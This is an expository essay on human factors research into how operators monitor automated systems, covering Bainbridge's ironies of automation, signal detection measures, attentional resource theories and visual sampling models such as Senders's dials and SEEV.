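# Human attention and the monitoring of automated systems

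## The job of watching a machine, and how detection is measured

Automation is any machine or program that carries out a function a person used to carry out. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude, and a control computer keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature. A person usually stays on as the operator, who watches the automation and must step in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have worried about this arrangement since the middle of the twentieth century because people are rather bad at watching for events that hardly ever happen.

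Airline pilots once flew by hand but now spend most of their time monitoring flight deck systems, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Training had not kept up with this change. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the office's investigators reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, according to PBS's *Report: government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*. Train drivers' work is changing in a similar way. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) deals with a grade of automation at which the train runs itself between stations while a driver stays in the cab, and warns that a lighter workload and monotonous watching may together cause mental fatigue.

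Researchers call the new job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a computer reads the state of the process and corrects it. In the outer loop, a person gives the computer instructions and reads what comes back. The person has six functions: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience.

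Monitoring is one item of the six, but on an ordinary day it takes up the whole shift. The operator has already done the planning and given the commands, and nothing calls for intervention. When something breaks, the operator has to work out what happened and act, perhaps within seconds. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists this "erratic mental workload" among the things that alienate people from automated work.

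### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic case that designers create the job of watching a machine without meaning to. Bainbridge was a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, and she used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Four years earlier, operators' errors had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), in a tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to remove operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge argued that nobody quite manages to remove them.

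She argues that designers think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which cause operating problems. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that is bound to include the hard cases, and the operator often gets little support for doing them.

One of these tasks is to take over when the automation cannot cope. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice's corrections make it swing back and forth around the target. This physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform more like a novice when taking over. The process is probably misbehaving at that moment and so takes more skill than usual to control. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process.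 People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator answering a sudden alarm doesn't have time to do this.

The other task is to watch the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The decline in detection over the course of a watch is now called the vigilance decrement. She concluded that looking out for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She added that operators stop monitoring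 well once the automation has run acceptably for a long time, a habit that later researchers named complacency.

Even a perfectly alert operator cannot check each decision as a computer makes it, because a computer that follows fully specified rules decides faster than a person, uses more variables and applies its criteria more exactly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. But if the plant's owners automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is strange to make human judgement the final check, a role Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

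She also thought the job was bad for the people doing it. She called it "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She suggested that the most successful systems, which need operators to step in least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

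The half-hour limit is probably the weakest part of this claim. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, found no evidence that controllers' vigilance declines significantly within their normal limit of two hours at a position. Controllers at that time still directed aircraft themselves, so the finding is weak evidence about people who only watch. Still, "impossible" looks too strong, and "unreliable" would be easier to defend.

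Experiments have had mixed results on whether monitoring a system is worse than controlling it by hand. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch describes, found that people noticed system failures better when they controlled the system themselves than when they monitored automation. Ephrath and Young, whom Bainbridge cites, found that overall control was better by hand when there was only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge inferred that computer help is most useful when workload is high. Workload is low on a quiet watch, so the operator may lose a good deal of contact with the system and get very little relief.

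Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the habit of treating the operator as an unreliable component. In their view, the variability that engineers want to remove keeps systems running, because people adapt where the design does not fit the work. They cite anaesthetic teams who went through an elaborate set-up before each operation so that a new monitoring system would show blood pressure in a form they could use. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. Measuring operators' performance by counting missed signals therefore leaves out the design faults they worked around.

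### Attention and workload

To attend to something is to take it in and think about it at the expense of other things. Selective attention means focusing on one source and ignoring the rest, as when a pilot reads the altimeter and ignores a conversation. Divided attention means keeping up with two or more sources at once. Some combinations are much easier than others. The National Research Council notes that controllers have little trouble speaking to pilots while watching the radar, but struggle to speak and follow a colleague's words at the same time. An operator's task is to notice the critical signal, a rare event such as a fault.

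Many theorists suppose that people divide a limited mental capacity, called attentional resources, among their tasks. On this view, mental workload is the share of those resources that the current tasks use. According to the National Research Council, researchers have no agreed definition of mental workload; some use the term to mean the demands of the task, and others the effort a person makes or feels. Underload is mental workload so low that performance may suffer.

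Light traffic does not guarantee a low workload, since waiting for something rare can be tiring. It does not guarantee safety either. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board examined 217 air traffic control incidents in 1990 and attributed 60 percent of the system errors to controllers' planning, judgement or lapses of attention. Most of the operational errors happened when traffic complexity was low. This is only suggestive, because if controllers spend most of their hours in light traffic, most errors will happen then even if the risk per hour is no higher.

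### Measuring detection

An operator who reports fewer faults late in a watch may have become worse at telling faults from normal running, or may see the same slight oddities as before but want more proof before reporting a fault. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish between these two explanations.

In signal detection theory, every reading gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more evidence on average than non-signals, but the amount varies from one occasion to the next, so the two ranges overlap. A faint fault can look less alarming than a harmless flicker. The observer sets a threshold, called the response criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it.

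Reporting a real signal is a hit, and staying silent is a miss. Reporting a signal when there is none is a false alarm, and staying silent then is a correct rejection. Two numbers describe the whole performance: the hit rate H, which is the proportion of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the proportion of non-signals the observer wrongly reports. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn these rates into separate measures of sensitivity and criterion:

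d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from non-signals. When d' is 0, the observer cannot tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, is 0 when the observer has no bias towards either answer and positive when the observer is biased towards saying "no signal".

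Suppose that early in a watch an observer reports 84 percent of signals and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of non-signals. Later, the observer reports 69 percent of signals and raises a false alarm on 7 percent of non-signals. The last row of the table shows another way the hit rate could fall to 69 percent.

| Stage of the watch | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.994 | −0.994 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
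| Later, a stricter criterion | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.496 | −1.476 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Later, lower sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.496 | −0.496 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the second row, misses have nearly doubled, from 16 in every 100 signals to 31, but d' is still about 2. The observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but now requires more evidence before reporting a signal, so both hits and false alarms fell. In the third row, hits fell, false alarms rose, and d' halved, but a supervisor who counted only missed faults could not distinguish this observer from the one in the second row.

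The proportion of correct answers isn't a reliable measure of ability either. With equal numbers of signals and non-signals, the formula in a University of Birmingham handout, 0.5 + (H − F)/2, gives 84 percent correct for the first row and about 81 percent for the second, so ability appears to have fallen slightly when it has stayed practically the same.

The right remedy for missed detections depends on whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a change in the criterion. Remedies that deal with the criterion would fail if sensitivity were to blame. Radiologists were once puzzled that they classified the same X-rays differently, until it emerged that some were readier than others to report disease. They were then told to go through all the images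 with a lenient criterion first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable. If one reading in a hundred is a real signal, then over 10,000 readings the observer in the first row catches 84 signals and raises 1,584 false alarms, while the observer in the second row catches 69 and raises 693. Whether avoiding 891 false alarms justifies missing 15 more signals depends on how serious each kind of error is. Experience can also affect the criterion. In a study by Bisseret, cited by the National Research Council, expert controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when two aircraft were on conflicting courses. Bisseret attributed the trainees' reluctance to uncertainty.

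d' is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the evidence follows a normal distribution for both signals and non-signals, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. Testing it requires observers to rate their confidence, because yes-or-no answers alone don't provide enough information.

Rare signals make d' hard to estimate. An operator who catches all five faults in a night has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of signals and non-signals, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92. This makes d' calculable, but an estimate based on five faults is still unreliable. Real watches rarely include many more, which is a major reason so much of the evidence comes from laboratories, where experimenters can make signals far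 more frequent.

Monitoring failures often begin long before the operator misses a signal. Operators have limited attention, and activity on the displays largely determines where they direct it. When little is happening, they check the automation less and think about or do other things, and then they miss the critical signal or attend to the wrong one. If they do take over, they may do so late and without a clear idea of what the system has been doing.

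## In what sense attention is limited, and whether capacity shrinks when little happens

A missed fault is harder to explain when the operator is idle than when the operator is busy. If attention were a fixed quantity, an operator on a quiet watch would have most of it to spare and should catch faults more easily than a busy one.

In *Attention and Effort*, Kahneman (1973) describes two schoolboys who are inattentive for different reasons. One reads a detective story while his teacher talks, so he has plenty of attention but directs it at the wrong thing. The other is drowsy and "has less attention to pay". An operator who misses a fault at three in the morning could resemble either boy. An alarm might redirect an operator whose thoughts are elsewhere, but it may not be enough for one whose capacity has fallen.

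### One pool of effort

Earlier theorists mostly attributed the limit to a bottleneck, a stage of mental processing that handles one thing at a time. Broadbent's filter theory puts the bottleneck before perception, so a party guest who follows one conversation does not in effect hear the others. Deutsch and Deutsch's theory puts it later, at the choice of a response, so the guest takes in the meaning of every conversation. Kahneman thought the evidence went against both theories, because selective attention affects what people perceive, contrary to Deutsch and Deutsch, but people can also divide their attention between messages, contrary to Broadbent.

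Kahneman proposed a general limit on mental work instead. A mental activity needs information, which is specific to that activity, and effort, which can go to any activity. He uses "effort", "capacity" and "attention" more or less interchangeably. The total effort available at any moment is limited, but people can divide it fairly freely among activities. Someone may therefore miss a signal because they have too little capacity, because their capacity is going to something else, or because the signal is too faint to detect with any amount of attention.

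How people divide their capacity depends partly on lasting dispositions to attend to anything new, anything that moves suddenly and any conversation in which they hear their own name. It also depends on intentions of the moment, such as listening to the voice in the right earphone, and on arousal, the body's general level of alertness. When two activities together need more capacity than is available, people tend to complete one of them. On a quiet watch, nothing on the displays is new or moving, so the operator has to rely mostly on intention to keep attending to them.

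Kahneman claims that people have little control over how hard they try. He compares effort to household electricity. Someone who puts bread in a toaster chooses to make toast but doesn't choose how much current the toaster draws, and the generator burns more fuel to meet the load. Kahneman suggests that even to save their own life, nobody can work as hard at remembering four digits for ten seconds as at multiplying 83 by 27 mentally.

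Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska tested this idea by giving people an easy task and a harder one, with either two or ten cents at stake on each trial. They measured the diameter of the pupil, which widens with mental effort. The larger stake made a marginal difference on the easy task and none on the harder one. The difficulty of the task had a much larger effect. However, an extra eight cents is a weak incentive, and Kahneman himself calls the study "far from conclusive".

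If he is right, telling operators to concentrate harder on a screen where nothing happens would do little good. They could choose whether to watch, but the task would limit how much effort they could put into watching.

Kahneman's model also assumes that people always use some capacity to monitor their surroundings, and that they withdraw it as their main task gets harder. Researchers measure this spare capacity by presenting a signal at an unpredictable moment during the main task. Missing the signal or responding unusually slowly indicates little spare capacity. By this reasoning, an operator with almost nothing to do should be very good at noticing unexpected events. But Kahneman also thinks that people have less total capacity when arousal is low. A quiet watch may therefore free capacity while reducing the total, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

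### When more attention would not help

In 1975, Norman and Bobrow distinguished between resource limits and data limits on performance, a distinction Young and Stanton include in their review of attention theories in *Attention and automation*. Performance is resource-limited when a person could improve it by paying more attention, and data-limited when the quality of the information holds it back. According to *Course Handout*, a set of teaching notes on the theory, performance typically rises quickly as a person puts in more resources, then more slowly, and levels off at the data limit. Most tasks have both a resource-limited and a data-limited region.

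Suppose a pressure gauge has a needle that trembles by two units either way. An operator who glances at it every ten minutes may miss a five-unit jump that lasts only three minutes, and more frequent glances would catch it. A one-unit jump would be hidden by the trembling, and staring at the gauge would hardly help. In signal detection theory, the trembling limits sensitivity (d'), however attentive the operator is. Steadying the needle would help more than demanding vigilance. A missed fault therefore does not by itself show that the operator's attention failed.

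### Several pools

If all tasks draw on one pool of capacity, then making one of two tasks done together harder should eventually harm performance on at least one of them. But Young and Stanton describe experiments by Wickens in which people did two tasks together perfectly well even when one became more difficult. In *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, Navon and Gopher developed a theory that allows for such results by supposing that people have more than one kind of capacity. They compared a person doing several tasks to a manufacturer making several products.

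In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens describes trying to identify the separate resources by comparing the results of more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once. He arrived at three distinctions and later added a fourth, between focal and ambient vision. Focal vision picks out detail, as in reading, while ambient vision covers the whole visual field and gives a sense of orientation and movement.

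| Distinction | A pair that should compete | A pair that should compete less |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and thinking, or choosing and making a response | Searching a display while rehearsing a number | Searching a display while steering |
| Spatial or verbal | Rehearsing a telephone number while reading a message | Rehearsing a telephone number while judging distances on a map |
| Seeing or hearing | Reading two displays | Reading a display while listening for a tone |
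| Focal or ambient vision | Reading a message while identifying a road sign | Reading a message while keeping a car in its lane |

Using different resources reduces interference between tasks but may not eliminate it. Someone who reads while listening to speech uses two senses, but both tasks involve perception and language. The theory would also explain why air traffic controllers find it harder to talk while listening to a colleague than while watching the radar. Talking and listening are both verbal, whereas watching the radar is largely spatial.

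Wickens and his colleagues turned the theory into a calculation. They score the demand of each of two tasks as 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and add the two scores. They then add 0 to 4 points for conflict, depending on how much the tasks share resources on the four distinctions, which gives a total between 0 and 8.

For example, an operator might watch a graph of reactor temperature, which is easy, while reading a repair manual, which is difficult. The demand score is 3. Both tasks involve perception, sight and focal vision, but the graph is spatial and the manual is verbal, so the conflict score is also 3 and the total is 6. If a colleague reads the manual aloud, the demand score stays at 3, but the tasks now share only the stage of perceiving and thinking, so the total falls to 4. The scores can be used to compare two arrangements, but Wickens warns that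 they cannot show whether performance under either would be acceptable.

Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of the calculation against data from a realistic driving simulator. People drove on roads of three levels of difficulty while doing an extra task, which they heard, saw near their view of the road, or saw lower down. The calculation accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the extra task interfered with responses to unexpected hazards, and 92 percent of the variation in how much driving interfered with the extra task. Both figures are very high, but they come from only nine combinations of road and display.

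The calculation predicted lane keeping poorly. Wickens suggests that drivers can hold a lane with ambient vision while looking down, and the tested version of the calculation did not distinguish between kinds of vision. Drivers also protected lane keeping at the expense of the other tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but Wickens offered them after seeing the results.

Measures of workload can also disagree with performance and with each other. *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, by Derrick and Wickens, describes an experiment in which people performed better when they combined two different tasks than when they combined two identical ones. They rated the combinations as equally difficult, but their heart activity indicated a higher workload with the different tasks.

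Some results fit a theory of working memory better than a theory of attentional resources. Young and Stanton discuss an experiment by Brown in which people tried to respond every three seconds while also searching a display or tracking a target. Their timing got worse, but their searching and tracking did not. If the tasks used separate resources, neither should have suffered much, and if they shared resources, both should have. Brown's explanation is that timing depends on the central executive of working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for short periods. The central executive also coordinates simultaneous tasks, so adding any second task would disturb the timing. Simple searching and tracking would not get worse because they use a separate visual and spatial store.

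Even if Wickens is right about separate resources, his theory explains little about quiet watches. He acknowledges that it matters when several tasks together overload a person, and hardly matters when the person has capacity to spare. He calls spare capacity "the ideal state" because the worker can use it if something unexpected happens. Researchers who worry about underload doubt that this capacity will be there when the operator needs it.

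### Whether "resources" explain anything

Navon (1984), in *Resources—a theoretical soup stone?*, attacked the whole idea of limited resources, although he had helped develop the multiple-resource version five years earlier. The title refers to a folk tale in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply the real ingredients. Navon suspected that the concept of resources likewise adds almost nothing to explanations of attention.

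Navon mainly argues that many of the results psychologists attribute to limited resources would be just as likely without them. He examined three tests that psychologists considered especially good at showing that a task depends on resources. The tests rely on finding an interaction between a task's difficulty and the resources available for it, such as a shortage of resources doing more harm when the task is hard. Navon argued that these tests work only under severe constraints.

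He also thought that the notion of resources reinforces itself, because a theorist can explain interference between two tasks by saying that they share a resource, and a lack of interference by saying that they use different ones. If the theorist is free to add resources to fit any result, no experiment can count against the theory. Theorists are tempted to do this. Boles, for example, whose work Wickens describes, distinguishes 17 separate resources. *A summary of resource theories from a behavioral perspective*, a review of the field, warns that multiple resources may become "too loose a set of faculties".

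Navon suggested that tasks may instead interfere through cross-talk, much as a telephone caller can hear somebody else's conversation on the line (Strayer and Drews, 2007, *Attention*). Someone who tries to remember one set of digits while reading another may mix them up, however much capacity they have. Wickens accepts that such confusions occur and that resources do not explain them.

The best reply to Navon is that circularity does little harm if the theory goes on to predict new results, as Navon himself conceded. Wickens adds a resource only if the distinction has a parallel in brain anatomy and corresponds to a choice a designer could make, such as between speech and a keyboard. Because he fixes these distinctions beforehand, the calculation can fail, as it did for lane keeping. The accounts based on confusion and interference are not yet detailed enough to predict performance on particular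 pairs of tasks, according to the same review that criticises multiple resources.

This reply seems good enough to justify using multiple resource theory to choose between displays. In *Is it processing capacity that is being defined?* (1998), Navon still called the need for resource theory in general questionable. His objection has more force when people explain a single missed fault by saying that the operator had run out of resources. Unless somebody measured the operator's resources independently, this only restates that the operator missed the fault. Any theory that says capacity shrinks needs an independent measure for the same reason.

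### Arousal and the inverted U

A familiar explanation of poor monitoring is that operators are not aroused enough. It relies on the Yerkes-Dodson law, under which performance improves as arousal rises, up to a peak, and then gets worse, forming an upside-down U on a graph. The peak comes at lower arousal for difficult tasks than for easy ones. An operator on a quiet night would be near the low-arousal end of the curve, where a little more stimulation should help.

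In 1908 Yerkes and Dodson gave mice electric shocks to teach them to tell a brighter option from a darker one. Stronger shocks helped the mice learn up to a point, but shocks beyond that point made learning worse. The most effective shock was stronger when the options were easy to tell apart. Kahneman calls this "a crude experiment with a few dozen mice", but he thinks its conclusions hold in an extraordinarily wide range of situations.

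Some of the evidence he cites involves people. Loud noise, which raises arousal, tends to improve performance on easy tasks and harm it on complex ones. Wilkinson found that noise and lack of sleep each harmed performance on a complex task, but that sleep-deprived people did better with noise than without it. The findings most relevant to monitoring are about extroverts, who some researchers believe are chronically less aroused than introverts. Their performance declines more over a long watch, and they benefit more from noise.

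This is still weak support for applying the curve to monitoring. Each stage of the argument is plausible, but researchers often infer arousal from the situation instead of measuring it, which lets the curve fit almost any result. If noise helps, the person must have been below the peak, and if it harms, they must have been at or beyond it. Noise can also affect people in ways other than by raising arousal. Kahneman reports Houston and Jones's suggestion that the struggle to ignore noise makes people better at suppressing other distractions. He concludes that researchers should attribute a change to arousal only if several ways of raising arousal, such as noise and stimulant drugs, produce it.

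The curve also does not explain why performance is poor at low arousal. Sleep-deprived people can do almost any task normally if they are motivated enough, so they can evidently still mobilise effort. Kahneman suggests that drowsy people either never properly take up the task or fail to notice how badly they are doing. If they don't notice their errors, nothing prompts them to try harder, and they settle into low arousal and poor performance. Telling sleep-deprived people how they are performing helps them a great deal. This account fits monitoring rather well, because an operator who misses a slight fault may not find out for hours.

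Arousal theories also cannot explain why people find long watches effortful, tiring and stressful, as Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) point out in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Some researchers think that watching drains attentional resources over time. This would explain the fatigue, but it would make monitoring a problem of too much work instead of too little.

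### Malleable attentional resources theory

Young and Stanton proposed, in their malleable attentional resources theory, that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Earlier theorists had allowed that age, mood and arousal might change a person's capacity, but thought these changes were slow. In Young and Stanton's theory, capacity adjusts to the demands of the current task, so automation can reduce a driver's capacity within a single drive.

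Suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity. Driving by hand takes 60, and dealing with a sudden obstacle takes 90, so the driver can cope. Now the car takes over the steering and speed, and the driver's work falls to 20 units. If capacity stays at 100, the driver has 80 units in reserve and should be able to take over and deal with the obstacle. If capacity has shrunk to 50 during this easy period, the driver no longer has the 90 units needed to deal with the same obstacle.

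Kahneman had already argued that effort follows demand and that capacity varies with arousal. Young and Stanton added the claim that underload harms performance because it shrinks capacity. Their explanation also requires capacity to recover slowly. In Kahneman's model, however, effort rises within moments of an increase in demand, and starting a task wakes a drowsy person. If capacity took half a minute to return from 50 units to 100, the driver would hit the obstacle, but if it took half a second, the earlier shrinkage would rarely matter.

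Young and Stanton published an experimental test of the theory in 2002. People drove a simulator with different amounts of automation, from none to full, and were told to do a visual side task only when driving left them time. They gave more correct answers on this task under full automation than when they drove by hand, so automation had clearly reduced the work of driving. By itself, this result is consistent with a fixed capacity, so it does not show that capacity shrank.

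The evidence that capacity shrinks comes from Young and Stanton's recordings of the drivers' gaze. They divided the number of correct answers by the seconds spent looking at the side task and called the result the attention ratio. The figures below are invented to show how the ratio works.

| | Manual driving | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
| Seconds looking at the side task | 100 | 250 |
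| Attention ratio (answers per second) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In this example the driver gives twice as many correct answers under automation but spends two and a half times as long on them. At the earlier rate, 250 seconds would have produced 250 answers. If capacity were fixed, the ratio should if anything rise, because a driver who has handed over the driving can give more attention to the side task during each second of looking at it. In the experiment the ratio fell as automation increased, so Young and Stanton inferred that the drivers had less capacity to apply.

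The obvious alternative explanation is that people worked more slowly because they had more time. Young and Stanton rejected this because the proportion of errors stayed constant, whereas people who slow down to be more accurate should make fewer errors. Their argument is weaker because the drivers could answer the side task whenever they liked. Someone who already gets nearly everything right can slow down without becoming noticeably more accurate, and pausing between answers need not affect accuracy at all.

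In the invented example, suppose that the driver under automation works on the side task for only 200 of the 250 seconds spent looking at it, and rests their eyes on it for the other 50 because the car needs no attention. They then give 200 answers in 200 seconds of work, the same rate as in manual driving, but the attention ratio still falls to 0.8 because it also counts the pauses. The ratio measures output per second of looking, so it reflects capacity only if people work equally hard whenever they look. Kahneman's model gives a reason to doubt that they do, because a task demands less effort when there is no time pressure.

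Young and Stanton did not measure arousal, so even if capacity did fall, the cause might have been ordinary drowsiness. They also did not make the automation fail, so the experiment does not show whether the drivers with the lowest ratios would have been worse at taking over, which is the theory's main practical claim. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people become less efficient at a side task when they have less driving to do, but only weak evidence that their capacity shrinks.

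Later research on long watches gives the theory little indirect support. Guidetti and his co-authors judge that the resource-drain explanation has attracted far more support than explanations based on underload. However, the underload explanations they considered concern attention drifting from the task rather than capacity shrinking, so their judgment is not direct evidence against the theory.

A better test would present the side task's items at a fixed, demanding pace, so that drivers could not slow down unnoticed, and would record pupil size as a separate measure of effort. The automation would then fail while the driver was already looking at the hazard. If capacity had shrunk, these drivers should cope worse than people who had been driving by hand. Both groups would have to know equally well what the traffic was doing, because, as Bainbridge argued, people who have only been watching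 also lack a current picture of the process. If the two groups coped equally well, the fault would probably lie in where the drivers' attention had gone, and there would be no need to suppose they had less of it.

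## How people choose where to look

An operator with attention to spare can still miss a fault by looking somewhere else. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so someone monitoring thirty displays has to look at them in turn, which researchers call sampling. Each look updates the operator on one display, and the operator has to assume that the others are roughly as they were when last checked.

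### Senders's dials

The psychologist John Senders tried to calculate how often people need to look at an instrument. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) starts from the view that attention has a bottleneck. After people look away from an instrument, they become less certain of its reading, both because the needle may have moved and because they forget what it showed. They look back when this uncertainty passes a certain level. If two instruments need checking at the same moment, the observer has to delay checking one and may miss an event on it.

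Senders took the ideal rate from communications engineering. A signal's bandwidth is its highest frequency, measured in cycles per second. Anyone can reconstruct a signal from regular samples if they take at least two for every cycle of that frequency. An observer therefore has to look at a needle with a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second every five seconds, and doesn't have to look at all at a needle that never moves.

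Senders and his colleagues tested this on five high school students. Each student watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second, and pressed a silent switch whenever a needle passed either limit. A look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes, so a person can look about 2.5 times per second. Monitoring all six dials required 2.4 looks per second, which left the students almost no time to spare. They practised for about ten hours before the researchers filmed their eyes.

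Equipment faults spoiled the comparison for two students. The other three looked more often at the faster dials, but the differences were smaller than the theory predicts.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Ideal looks per second | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
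| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last column corrects for repeated looks the camera could not distinguish. If a student finished reading a dial and immediately read it again, the film showed one long look. Senders and his colleagues assumed students chose each dial at random, in proportion to its bandwidth. The fastest dial accounts for 40 percent of the total bandwidth, so 40 percent of the looks at it should have followed another look at the same dial. Dividing the observed rate of 0.49 by the remaining 0.6 gives the corrected rate of 0.82.

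In theory, each extra cycle per second of bandwidth should bring two extra looks per second. The students' looks rose by only about 0.6 per second, or 1.34 after the correction. But the correction uses proportions taken from the theory being tested, so it probably makes the theory seem more accurate than it is. With or without the correction, the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as they needed to, and looked at the fastest too rarely.

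Forgetting could explain the extra looks at slow dials, because the ideal gap between looks at the slowest was more than 15 seconds. The needles also swung rather like pendulums, which made them easier to predict than random movements. When Senders and his colleagues switched to random signals, the students complained that the task was much harder. The two students whose films were analysed came closer to the ideal rate, although they still looked at the slow dials too often.

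The ideal rate of two looks per cycle is enough to reconstruct a needle's whole path, but most operators only want to know whether the needle has passed a limit. A fast needle that stays far from its limit needs few looks. Senders and his colleagues recognised this, and argued that the rate of looking should follow bandwidth only when the needles swing about equally far and have similar limits.

One of the equipment faults produced the result most relevant to a quiet watch. The fastest dial received no signal while one student was being filmed, so its needle never moved. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 times in the third. By the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She divided the looks this freed up roughly equally among the other five dials.

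This is one person over ten minutes, so it is weak evidence. According to the theory, she was right to stop looking at the needle, because a motionless needle provides no new information. But a needle can also be motionless because the instrument has broken, as this one had. An operator who stops checking a broken instrument may be slow to notice if it starts working again.

Senders and his colleagues designed the theory for people working close to their limit. They thought underload was harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. That makes it risky to apply their ideal rate to a control room where almost nothing moves.

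### Movement at the edge of vision

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and a modern eye tracker. Participants watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. The relationship between bandwidth and looking was almost identical to the one in Senders's uncorrected data.

In the new experiment, participants already favoured the faster dials in the first 15 seconds of a video, although they had practised for only 20 seconds with a single dial. This is surprising because Senders thought that people needed long training to learn how each instrument behaves.

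Eisma and his co-authors also recorded the pointers' positions, which Senders had not been able to match with eye movements. People were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer close to the line as at one 45 degrees away. They also tended to look at a pointer while it was moving fast, either toward the line or away from it.

*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* identifies three models of looking in Senders's work, and these results help to choose between them. In the periodic model, people look at each dial at fixed intervals. In the random constrained model, they choose the next dial at random, but are more likely to choose faster dials. In the conditional model, the time of the next look depends on what they saw in the last one. The evidence favours the conditional model, but people also seem to respond to dials they are not looking at directly.

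Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by blocking peripheral vision. In half the trials, the 33 participants saw only a circle, slightly larger than one dial, around the point they were looking at. For each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, they made 0.47 extra looks per second with a full view but only 0.095 with the restricted view. They detected 46.8 percent of the crossings with the full view and 31.1 percent with the restricted view. They also pressed the key less often when nothing had crossed, so part of the drop in detection may be due to greater caution about pressing.

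Much of people's apparent knowledge of the dials was therefore probably a reaction to movement in the corner of the eye. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the dials changed places every minute and people had little time to learn where the fast ones were. Even with the restricted view, they spent a larger share of their time on the fast dials by the end of each minute. An operator who has worked at the same panel for years presumably relies more on memory.

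### The four terms of SEEV

Wickens and his colleagues combined these influences in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the model is a weighted sum:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is how likely a person is to look at area A. The capital letters are ratings of that area for salience (S), effort (EF), expectancy (EX) and value (V), and the small letters are weights that set how much each rating counts. Researchers can compare P(A) across several areas to predict how people will divide their looking time.

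Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings, as a flashing light or a fast needle does. A quiet display has very little salience, and some faults add none, such as a sensor that freezes at a normal reading. Designers can add an alarm, but Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, warn that people can miss even a salient alert. Whether they notice it also depends on what they are doing and what else is on the display.

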